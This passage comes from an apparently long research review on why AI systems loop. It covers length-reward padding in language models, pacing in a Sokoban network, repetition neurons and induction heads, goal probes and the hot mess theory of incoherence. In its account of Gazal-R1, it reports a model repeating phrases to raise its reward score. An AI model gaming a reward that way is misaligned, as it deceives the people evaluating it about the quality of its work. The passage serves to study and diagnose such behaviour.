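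The separate penalty at the maximum length offers another clue, because padding raises the reward only if the response ends before the limit. A model that had learned to pad effectively should usually stop before the limit, whereas a stuck model should often continue until it is cut off. An investigator could compare how the repetitive responses end in early and late copies of the model.

None of these runs tested whether the finished model was pursuing length. The model's input did not include the reward formula, so a run-time test would need a model that could read the rule. For instance, developers could train a model on two kinds of problem, each with instructions stating whether a wrong answer loses more or fewer points as it gets longer. They could then reword the rules and swap them between the two kinds. If the padding followed the stated rule, it would depend on the payoff. If it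 stayed with the same kind of problem as in training, it would look more like a habit.

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, also report this behaviour in a 32-billion-parameter medical language model. They trained it with the reward of Yeo and colleagues and found that the model tended to repeat phrases to raise its score, so they added a penalty based on repeated runs of three words. They describe the tendency without measuring it, and because they used the same kind of reward, their report can't show whether other length rewards have this effect. Training also went through an unstable period in which the model added meaningless phrases and put almost every word in bold, before it recovered. Filler can evidently come from unstable training as well as from a reward for length.

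### A penalty where repetition did not pay

Penalising repetition can do harm when the reward wasn't encouraging repetition. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained models to give shorter answers, using a reward that padding never raises. Their program records the length of the shortest correct response so far to each problem. A new correct response earns a bonus if it is shorter than the record and loses points if it is longer. A wrong response loses points if it is longer and neither gains nor loses if it is shorter.

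In one experiment, Huang and colleagues added a repetition penalty, modelled on that of Yeo and colleagues, equal to the fraction of a response's tokens that belonged to repeated runs of three tokens. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on school mathematics, 8 on intermediate problems and 9 on competition problems. They suspect the penalty was too strong, and suggest basing it on longer runs and giving it less weight.

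That explanation is plausible. Mathematical writing often reuses short phrases and pieces of an equation, so a careful solution can contain many repeated runs of three tokens. The penalty could also break a rule that Huang and colleagues had built into the reward, that every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. A correct response twice as long as the record scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 before the penalty. If half its tokens belong to repeated runs, its score becomes −0.2. A short wrong response with a tenth of its tokens in such runs scores −0.1, so training would favour the wrong response.

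However, shorter answers alone may explain much of the loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that had no repetition penalty and compared each response's length with the average for earlier correct responses instead of the shortest. It shortened the answers about as much, and accuracy fell almost as far. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the average number of tokens in a response.

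| Version | School problems | Intermediate problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.7; 2,066 | 79.2; 6,449 | 29.4; 14,615 |
| Shortest correct response as the standard | 79.1; 661 | 81.1; 2,978 | 26.6; 8,171 |
| The same, with the repetition penalty | 73.6; 404 | 73.1; 2,782 | 17.7; 6,996 |
| Average correct response as the standard | 74.5; 413 | 74.9; 2,676 | 18.3; 7,487 |

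The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model needed its repetition, but it does show that a fall in repetition after retraining isn't enough to call the change a success. If the repeated text had only been padding, accuracy should have stayed the same or improved, as it did for Yeo and colleagues. If accuracy falls, the developer should check whether some of the repetition was useful.

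### Pacing in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning over about two billion steps. The network sometimes walked in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which they called pacing.

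The network loses 0.1 points for every step, but pacing can still raise its expected score by giving it more computation. It gains 1 point for placing a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries internal activations from one step to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each move, so every extra step allows nine more layers of computation on the same puzzle. Walking in a circle of four steps loses 0.4 points, so, ignoring the rewards for single boxes, it raises the expected score if the extra computation raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. The true threshold is somewhat higher because training gives less weight to later rewards.

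Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that training had encouraged the network to pace because pacing gave it time to plan. They collected 13,702 cycles on levels of medium difficulty, merging any that overlapped. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage.

To see what happened to the plan during a cycle, they trained a probe on the network's activations to predict the direction in which the network would later push a box from each square. To check that the network uses this information, they altered the activations to indicate a different push, and the box moved accordingly in 49 per cent of cases on average. The figure rose to about 83 per cent when they counted a case as a success if the box could be redirected in any of the three other directions, as long as the push did not obviously ruin the level.

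They scored the probe's predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 per cent that falls if the probe predicts pushes that never happen or misses ones that do. They measured this on hard levels, comparing each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle at the same point in another game.

| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in F1 per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
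| Growth of the plan per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The network tended to pace when its plan was poor, and the plan then improved about 60 per cent faster than usual. This fits the proposal but is weak evidence by itself. A plan that scores 51 per cent has more room to improve than one that scores 68 per cent, and might have improved just as fast if the network had been walking towards a box. Comparing cycles with other steps that began with equally poor plans would remove this problem. The improvements inside and outside cycles also overlapped considerably, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some cycles were probably accidental.

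### Giving the network time without the circling

The experiments that supplied the extra computation in another way are more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra computation by showing it the same picture several times and ignoring the moves it chose. Six of these steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. This resembles letting a mouse drink its reward before the test, because the network received what pacing normally provides without having to pace.

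The extra thinking steps also raised the share of levels solved by about 4.7 percentage points. On the levels solved only with them, the network without them had placed its first box about four steps too early. In one case, the network had walked back and forth several times before pushing anything, but with the thinking steps it went straight to the right box.

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each cycle, just as the network was about to begin it, with the same number of thinking steps. On at least 60 per cent of levels, the network then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. Half of the levels in its training set have solutions of 30 steps or fewer, so in many games this covers all the remaining play. On those levels, the cycle's effect therefore came mostly from the extra time rather than the walking. A perfect match would be unlikely, because the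 network sees a slightly different picture at each step when it walks.

These experiments did not change the trained network's weights. To find out what training had selected, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that had an extra action, standing still. The networks lost 0.1 points for each move and 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points for each step they stood still, depending on the version. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the networks did it, but the total number of steps they spent standing still or circling remained roughly constant.

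The important result is that the total time wasted stayed constant as the penalty for standing still fell. If the networks had stood still only because the penalty was small, the total would have risen. Instead, they replaced one way of waiting with another that carried a smaller penalty, which is what the planning explanation predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the share of levels solved varied between 60 and 70 per cent across the versions. Taufeeque and colleagues regard that as similar performance, but a less capable network may need to wait for different reasons.

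Networks of other designs could help estimate how many cycles are accidental. In a smaller network that runs a single layer once per move, extra thinking time removed about 60 per cent of early cycles instead of 75. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more of its cycles were accidents. They also trained a network with no memory between moves. It plans afresh each time, so waiting doesn't improve its plan, and they conclude that it can't pace to gain time. Any cycles it made would need another cause, so counting them would give a useful baseline.

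Accidental cycles can occur when a network has not settled on a route. On a level that Taufeeque and colleagues designed with two equally good routes, the network took three steps right, returned to the start and went left, which was a cycle by their definition. When they altered its activations slightly on the first step to favour either route, it followed that route without turning back.

### Circling when the level is lost

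The same network also circles after it has made a level impossible to solve, and it continues until the game reaches its time limit, which was 120 steps in most of the tests. Taufeeque and colleagues left this late circling out of their comparison of how much the network loses by waiting, because the totals would otherwise have depended mainly on the time limit.

A short recording of this might look like pacing at the start of a level, but more computation can't help when the level has no solution. The reward doesn't favour circling either, since every other move also loses 0.1 points. The network circles because it has nothing left to achieve, which makes this a stuck loop. Thinking steps should distinguish the two cases, because they removed most of the early cycles but should make little difference to the late ones if this explanation is right.

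On one training level, the network got into a loop that looks more purposeful. Two boxes belonged on different targets, but the network tried to put both on the same one. It put one box on the target, removed it to make room for the other, and then kept swapping them indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this with a known weakness of planning programs that handle each part of a task separately, and say the loop is rare.

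Each placement earns 1 point and each removal loses 1, so the swaps cancel out and the network loses 0.1 points for every step. An investigator who knew only that placing a box earns a point could mistake the swapping for a rewarded loop like the boat's. If the designers had left out the penalty for removing a box, the loop would have gained points overall whenever the network needed fewer than ten steps per placement. The same behaviour would then have had a different explanation, so the investigator needs to calculate the total reward for a complete round of the loop, including penalties.

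### Whether the network represents the benefit of pacing

The early cycles give the network computation that it uses to solve more levels, which is the task the designers intended. The retraining experiment indicates that training selected the cycles for this reason. In the terms used here, most of them are rewarded loops, but it is harder to say whether they are also pursued loops.

The running network mostly stopped pacing when it got thinking time without having to pace for it, which is the evidence for pursuit. But the same result could come from a simple cue, namely whether the plan has settled. While the plan is unsettled, the network may not strongly favour any push, and so may make harmless moves instead. Once the plan settles, one push stands out and the network makes it. Extra thinking time would then stop the pacing by settling the plan, and the network wouldn't need to represent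 that waiting leads to better plans. Training could still have favoured this arrangement over one in which an unsettled plan led to reckless pushes.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs of something more elaborate and found few. A probe for whether the network was currently in a cycle reached an F1 of 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for a rule that always answers yes, which they took to suggest that the network doesn't represent whether it is pacing. They also failed to find separate values for competing plans, which would have suggested that the network weighs plans against each other before acting. A failed probe can't rule out a representation in some other form, but the burden of proof is on anyone who claims there is one.

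*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, explains in more detail why waiting helps. It partly works out the algorithm inside a recurrent Sokoban network. The network stores its future moves in particular groups of activations, and its weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another path can replace it. These operations take computation, so a network whose first path is blocked benefits from extra time before it moves a box. The network does plan the boxes' moves, but this mechanism can work without any plan to wait.

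A stronger test of pursuit would use one of the networks that learned to stand still. An investigator could disable standing still on levels where the network normally uses it and see whether it paces instead. If it pushed a box at once, its waiting was probably tied to that one action. A switch to pacing would show more flexibility, although the network might have kept pacing as a second habit from earlier in its training. To make that explanation less likely, the investigator could offer a way to gain time that never occurred in training, such as a button that freezes the game for several steps. The network would first need to learn what the button does, which may be impossible if its weights are fixed and it has no experience of such buttons. In that case, its failure to use the button would be weak evidence about whether it was pursuing time to think.

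For a developer, deciding what to do about a loop is often easier than deciding whether the system is pursuing what the loop brings about. A rule against revisiting squares would have stopped the pacing but also removed some of the network's time to plan. Adding an easier way to wait replaced much of the pacing while preserving that time.

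## Reading the system's internal state

An investigator who has a model's weights can record the numbers the network computes while it loops, and change them to see what happens. If the network is copying earlier text and gives the copied text a higher probability with each repeat, that fits a stuck loop, but a rewarded habit could use the same mechanism. Only a pursued loop requires the network to represent the outcome and act on it, so internal evidence is better for showing that a loop is pursued than for telling a stuck loop from a rewarded one.

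Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The network keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which respond to patterns in the current token's vector.

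### Entropy and state collapse

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives each possible token i a probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and at complete certainty it is zero. Duan and colleagues measured the drop towards zero at the start of a loop in a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, for loops of both digits and sentences.

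They also compared the model's activations at the same token, such as the "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive rounds of a loop. They used cosine similarity, which for two vectors x and y is x·y / (|x||y|). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because it ignores length, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 although they are 5 apart, so the researchers also measured distance. As the loop went on, the similarity rose to nearly 1 and the distance fell to nearly 0.

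Duan and colleagues call this a state collapse. Nearly identical input accounts for part of it, so a model that prints a song's chorus several times at the user's request should show some of the same collapse. Measuring that case too would show how much of the collapse is specific to failure.

### Recognising a loop and predicting one

A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the state as looping if the total passes a threshold. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier and two more flexible kinds on the activations of two models. All of them separated looping from normal states with 99.1 to 99.8 per cent accuracy.

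That accuracy doesn't help to explain the loops, because the classifiers learned from examples labelled only as looping or normal and can't distinguish between causes. A similar classifier trained on the CoastRunners boat would probably put a boat that circles for points in the same class as one that circles out of habit. A loop's regularity isn't a sign that it's aimless either, because a player who has found the best circuit has no reason to vary it.

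To train a classifier to recognise the cause of a loop, researchers would need loops whose causes they already knew. They could reward one copy of a model for repeating itself, leave another copy without a skill it needs to solve its problems, and collect loops from both. They would then have to test the classifier on other models and tasks, because it might have learned only to recognise which copy produced the text.

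The same activations can also give early warning of a loop, because the classifier's score tends to rise while the model is still repeating ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence i, computed the classifier's score xᵢ, and kept a cumulative sum:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in responses that don't loop. One odd sentence raises the sum only briefly, while a lasting shift keeps raising it. Suppose r is −1 and five sentences score −1.2, −0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The sums after each sentence are 0, 0.2, 1.7, 3.1 and 4.7. If the alarm requires a sum above 3 for two sentences in a row, it goes off at the fifth.

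Across eight models, this method caught 64 to 76 per cent of sentence loops before they began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It raised a false alarm on 24 to 34 per cent of the responses that didn't loop. When the sum didn't have to stay high for several sentences, the method caught 72 to 86 per cent of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40 and 62 per cent.

Duan and colleagues tested on sets in which about half the responses looped. In ordinary use, where loops are rarer, most alarms would be false. If 5 responses in 100 looped, a detector that caught 76 per cent of them and gave false alarms on 28 per cent of the rest would raise about 30 alarms, of which about 4 would be correct. Such an alarm could justify a closer look at a response, but hardly justifies ending it.

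The researchers left digit loops out of the warning system because repeated digits are often part of a correct calculation.

The events just before a loop are better evidence of its cause than the loop's regularity. Before many sentence loops, the model wrote that it couldn't solve the problem, and its attention to words such as "But" and "Wait" peaked. This fits a stuck loop, since a rewarded loop could begin without difficulty in the task. However, a start without signs of difficulty isn't evidence of reward, since digit loops can grow out of a long calculation even in models with no reasoning training.

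### How attention and copying sustain a loop

Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the looping models, Duan and colleagues found that most of the weight went to the first few tokens, which attract attention almost regardless of their content, and to the latest 128 tokens. Once a 30-token sentence starts repeating, those 128 tokens soon hold about four copies of it, which helps explain why each repetition makes the next more likely. *LoopGuard* (2026) shows the same narrowing in its attention maps, where heads across several layers stay fixed on a short repeated passage at the end of the text.

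These measurements show where attention goes during a loop. Researchers have to switch off parts of the network to find out which ones keep the loop going.

Induction heads are the most obvious possible cause of a stuck loop. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely, so after "a b c d a" it makes "b" more likely. This helps a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

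Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that have a similar role. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small models and compared each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. The neurons whose activation rose most were concentrated in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

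Setting these neurons to zero reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. Setting random neurons to zero had a smaller effect. Hiraoka and Inui therefore attribute about 30 per cent of the problem to these neurons and leave the other 70 per cent unexplained. They also forced the neurons on in texts that had not looped. Typically, the model finished its sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general. Forcing random neurons on also caused many loops, so some loops may come from disturbing the network rather than from these particular neurons.

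Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured what a model loses when these parts are switched off. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons. Switching off the 31 strongest induction heads sharply reduced repetition in 100 texts that had originally looped, but it also removed much of the model's ability to learn from examples. When the model was given ten labelled letter or word sequences, the share of pattern-following sequences it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last layers caused a similar loss, while switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition and lowered recognition by only a few points.

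Loops therefore use machinery that the model needs for ordinary work, so induction head activity during a loop doesn't show that the loop is a malfunction. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that repetition starts when induction heads outweigh the other heads in shaping the output. Doan and colleagues' results fit this theory only partly, because removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and removing more than the top 3 per cent of induction heads made it rise again.

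### How specific the switches are

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, studied features instead of single neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. These items, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as political campaigns. The table gives their repeat score for questions that ask for a list. The score rises towards 1 as more of a text consists of repeated words.

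| Model and layer | Unchanged | Ordinary features turned up | Repetition features turned up | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Yao and colleagues selected the repetition features by turning up each feature and keeping those that raised the repeat score to 0.4 or more. The ordinary features were those that didn't, so the selection guaranteed much of the difference between the middle two columns. The last column is better evidence because turning features down played no part in choosing them. The effect there is smaller, and it almost disappears on simple factual questions, which produced little repetition to begin with. The features that appeared in more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times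 and mathematics, so some may represent topics that tend to produce repetition rather than repetition itself.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tests whether editing one neuron's output stops loops, including on prompts that weren't used to choose the edit. The researchers asked four Gemma 4 models for long lists, such as the 88 constellations. In one response, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops in 128 responses to the prompts used to choose the edit. In 96 responses to other prompts, the same edit ended five of the six loops but created three new ones, leaving four.

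The researchers' final edits for the four models did better, reducing loops on those other prompts from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. They compared each edit with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. The selected edit beat all five in the second-smallest model but did no better than chance in the 26-billion-parameter model. The method for ranking components was also unstable. When the researchers repeated it on six other looping responses from each model, the top-ranked layer never matched the one they had originally selected. They concluded that the edits can suppress particular failures but don't identify a universal loop circuit.

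The larger models' behavior after the edits is more helpful for diagnosis. When allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they often stopped repeating themselves word for word and began correcting themselves endlessly, returning to the same uncertain fact in new words. The researchers suspect that the models couldn't recall the fact, which editing the copying machinery couldn't supply. If so, the original repetition was a stuck loop. But a model pursuing length might also switch to new wording, so an investigator could test the suspicion by supplying the missing fact and checking whether the model then finished its list.

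Copying may also begin before the middle and last layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared what each layer added to the residual stream from one token to the next, mostly in models that take images as well as text. They found signs of repetition in the early layers. Damping part of the stream there reduced looping by 57 per cent on average, but the effect varied widely. In one model, the loop rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when altered images set off the loops, but only from 32 to 28 per cent for one kind of text prompt. Attackers' methods produced most of these loops, so they may not resemble loops that occur without an attack.

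### The same text from different mechanisms

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) showed that identical loops can have different mechanisms. They gave Pythia models, which have only learned to predict text, the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82 per cent led to repetition. For each loop, the researchers then made a second prompt that contained the repeated passage twice. Both prompts led to the same output, so any internal difference had to come from how the model produced it.

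The 1.4-billion-parameter model began with low confidence after the copied prompt and became more certain with each round, but after the ordinary sentence it was confident from the first round. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how far each attention head favoured the loop's next token over its closest rival. Two heads favoured the loop's token in both cases, but one head in layer 8 favoured it after ordinary sentences and the rival after copied prompts. These are estimates from each head's output, because the researchers did not switch the heads off to measure their effect.

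This weakens the prediction that, after an investigator clears the context, a stuck loop would rebuild gradually, while a model would repeat a heavily rewarded loop with near certainty from the first round. Nobody had rewarded the Pythia models for repetition, yet when they looped after ordinary sentences, they repeated with high confidence from the start, so early certainty is poor evidence that a loop was rewarded.

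What causes a loop during training is a separate question from how the network produces it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with those based on copying circuits, and notes that nobody has compared them across a broad set of independently trained models. Both explanations can be true. The paper cites Hernandez and colleagues (2022), who found that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads. Reward could also affect these heads, by strengthening them. Switching them off might then stop a loop that reward produced, just as it would stop a stuck loop.

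### Looking for a goal inside an agent

Evidence of pursuit has to come from what the network represents about outcomes. Arghal and colleagues looked for such representations in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids to a marked square. They took activations from three tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model's written reasoning, and from three more after that reasoning. A probe predicted what was in a given square, such as a wall, the agent or the goal, from these activations and the square's coordinates.

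A probe made from a small neural network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on grids of 11 by 11. A linear probe identified 39.1 per cent correctly on those grids. The neural network probe tended to mark a whole patch of squares as the goal, but its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against the grid decoded from its internal state. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction. The same check could help explain loops. If an agent shuttles between two squares and the decoded goal keeps switching sides, each step may be a sensible move towards a goal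 that the model keeps misplacing. The study did not test this, because it cut runs short to exclude such shuttling.

The 58 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On a grid with few walls, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so many mistaken moves would look correct even on a map with randomly misplaced positions. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent for the decoded map. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions can also make more moves count as right.

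A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves from its activations. With activations from after the written reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. Longer plans were easier to predict before the reasoning, although the probe got the first five moves all correct in only 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do that about once in a thousand tries, but routes often continue in a straight line, so guessing straight lines would work better.

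Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, and a powerful probe can compute an answer that the activations only partly encode. Arghal and colleagues took precautions against the second problem. Their plan probe predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't construct a plausible route from its own earlier predictions. They also varied the probe's size. If the probe were solving the maze itself, the largest version should have consistently performed best, but it didn't.

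The first problem remains. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at either the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at tokens like those the probes had read made no difference. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so the result mainly shows that the model uses the grid it receives.

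A model can also represent a goal's position without having that goal. The prompt contains the marked square, so a probe that finds it shows only that the model has registered its position. The same method might find the useless key that Arghal and colleagues placed in some grids. To distinguish the goal from the position, an investigator could keep the grid the same and tell the agent to reach the key in one run and the marked square in another. The output of a probe for the current goal should change with the instructions.

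### What would show that a loop is pursued

Suppose an investigator suspects that the boat in CoastRunners is steering for points. The investigator could colour each target to show whether it currently gives points, change the colours from run to run, and train the boat until it responded to them. The investigator would then train a probe to read the network's representation of which targets give points. While the boat was circling, the investigator would alter that representation so that it marked a different cluster as giving points, but leave the actual targets alone. If the boat left its circle and went to the other cluster, its representation of which targets give points would be guiding the loop.

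If the loop simply stops after such a change, that is much weaker evidence, because almost any large disturbance might stop it. The table lists the main checks.

| Result | Another possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the payoff from the activations | The probe works it out for itself | Try smaller probes, and train one on the raw input for comparison |
| The probe is accurate | The network holds the fact without using it | Alter the representation and watch the behaviour |
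| Altering the representation redirects the loop | A change of that size has this effect by chance | Make random changes of the same size in the same layer |
| The change works on the runs used to find it | The investigator picked it because it worked there | Repeat it on new runs |

This kind of test is feasible at least in small networks, since altering the planned pushes in the Sokoban network often redirected a box. But those pushes were the network's plan for the boxes, and the probes detected no sign that the network represented the benefit of pacing.

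If an intervention fails to redirect a loop, the loop could still serve a proxy objective. The network might represent the payoff across many layers, and changing one layer could leave the others intact.

### The model's own account

A model that writes out its reasoning may appear to explain why it is looping. In one Gemma 4 response, the 31-billion-parameter model kept returning to the title of a television episode. It wrote "I am looping", which was accurate, and then wrote that it would list the titles correctly, but the loop continued. Other responses repeated lines such as "Let me start over".

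What a system writes about its own loop is weak evidence of a motive. The same network produces both the loop and the explanation, one probable token at a time, and a sentence about being confused is a likely continuation of confused text, whatever caused the confusion. Once that sentence is part of the loop, repeating it adds no evidence, so an investigator should count twenty copies of "I must be hallucinating" as one remark. People's reports can mislead in a similar way, as Powers's demonstration with the mouse and the rectangle showed.

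Written reasoning can still influence what a model does. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, the model was almost certain of its next move by the time it had finished reasoning. This doesn't show that its stated reasons affected the choice, because a text that ends by choosing "left" will make "left" nearly certain either way. An investigator can test a stated reason by editing it. If an agent writes that it is rerunning a test because the last result was unclear, the investigator could change only that sentence, to say that the result was clear, and see whether the agent still reruns the test. If it does, the stated reason probably wasn't what kept the loop going.

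The model's written text is most useful for identifying possible proxy objectives. If the model mentions points, answer length or passing a check, the investigator can change that outcome in a payoff test. The absence of such a remark is only weak evidence against a proxy objective, because a model can respond to a reward without having learned to mention it.

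## How far the tendency to fail incoherently should count

Some researchers argue that capable AI systems mostly fail by behaving inconsistently, rather than by pursuing a wrong goal. Their measurements are less direct evidence about loops than they first appear, although the claim, if true, might seem to make "stuck" a sensible default explanation before an investigator tests a loop.

### The hot mess theory

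In an essay on AI risk, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a hot mess theory, in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that less of what they do serves one consistent set of goals. Many people fear that a highly intelligent AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it would do great harm along the way. This fear assumes that coherence increases with intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein questioned that assumption by pointing out that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, change their goals and undermine their own plans.

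He tested the theory by asking researchers he knew in neuroscience and machine learning for their opinions. Volunteers drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

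Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and its raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also noted that people may understand less of what an intelligent creature is doing, so its well-motivated actions may look incoherent to them. Loops can be misread in the same way. The Sokoban network's pacing looked pointless until researchers found that it gave the network time to plan.

A system can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40.

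### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein added in a footnote that the theory could be put in terms of bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes him, later turned this into a measurement. They give a model the same task many times. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely the separate results scatter around that average. The two add up to the total error:

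error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model does the same thing on every attempt, and it approaches 1 when the attempts vary widely but their average is almost correct.

For example, an answer to a multiple-choice question with four options can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the first option is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A wrong answer such as (0, 1, 0, 0) differs from it by 1 in two places, which gives a squared error of 2. If every attempt gives that same wrong answer, the average is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the squared bias is 2, the variance is 0, and error-incoherence is 0.

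Now suppose the attempts are split evenly among the three wrong answers. The average is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its squared distance from the correct answer is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3. Each attempt lies at a squared distance of (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3 from the average. The total error is still 2, so error-incoherence is (2/3)/2 = 1/3.

| Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
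|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Split evenly over the three wrong answers | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Split evenly over all four answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise split over the wrong answers | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.2 | 0.93 |

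In the last two rows, a model that is usually right but always makes the same mistake when it is wrong scores 0.90, almost as much as one whose mistakes vary. In general, if a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability e and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence on that question is 1 − e. A high score on a question may therefore mean only that the model often succeeds, not that its failures differ from one another.

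For their main results, Hägele and colleagues use an error formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but they report that squared error gives qualitatively similar results.

### What Hägele and colleagues found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and real software faults from SWE-bench. Other questions asked about attitudes that matter for safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they sampled three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

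Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. It was higher for questions that a model reasoned about longer on average. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than those with less, although accuracy was similar. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench for attempts with more actions.

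The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but larger Llama 3 models did not have higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended closer to that point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Decoding was greedy throughout, so this variance comes from starting the networks at 4,096 different points, not from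 repeated attempts at the same problem.

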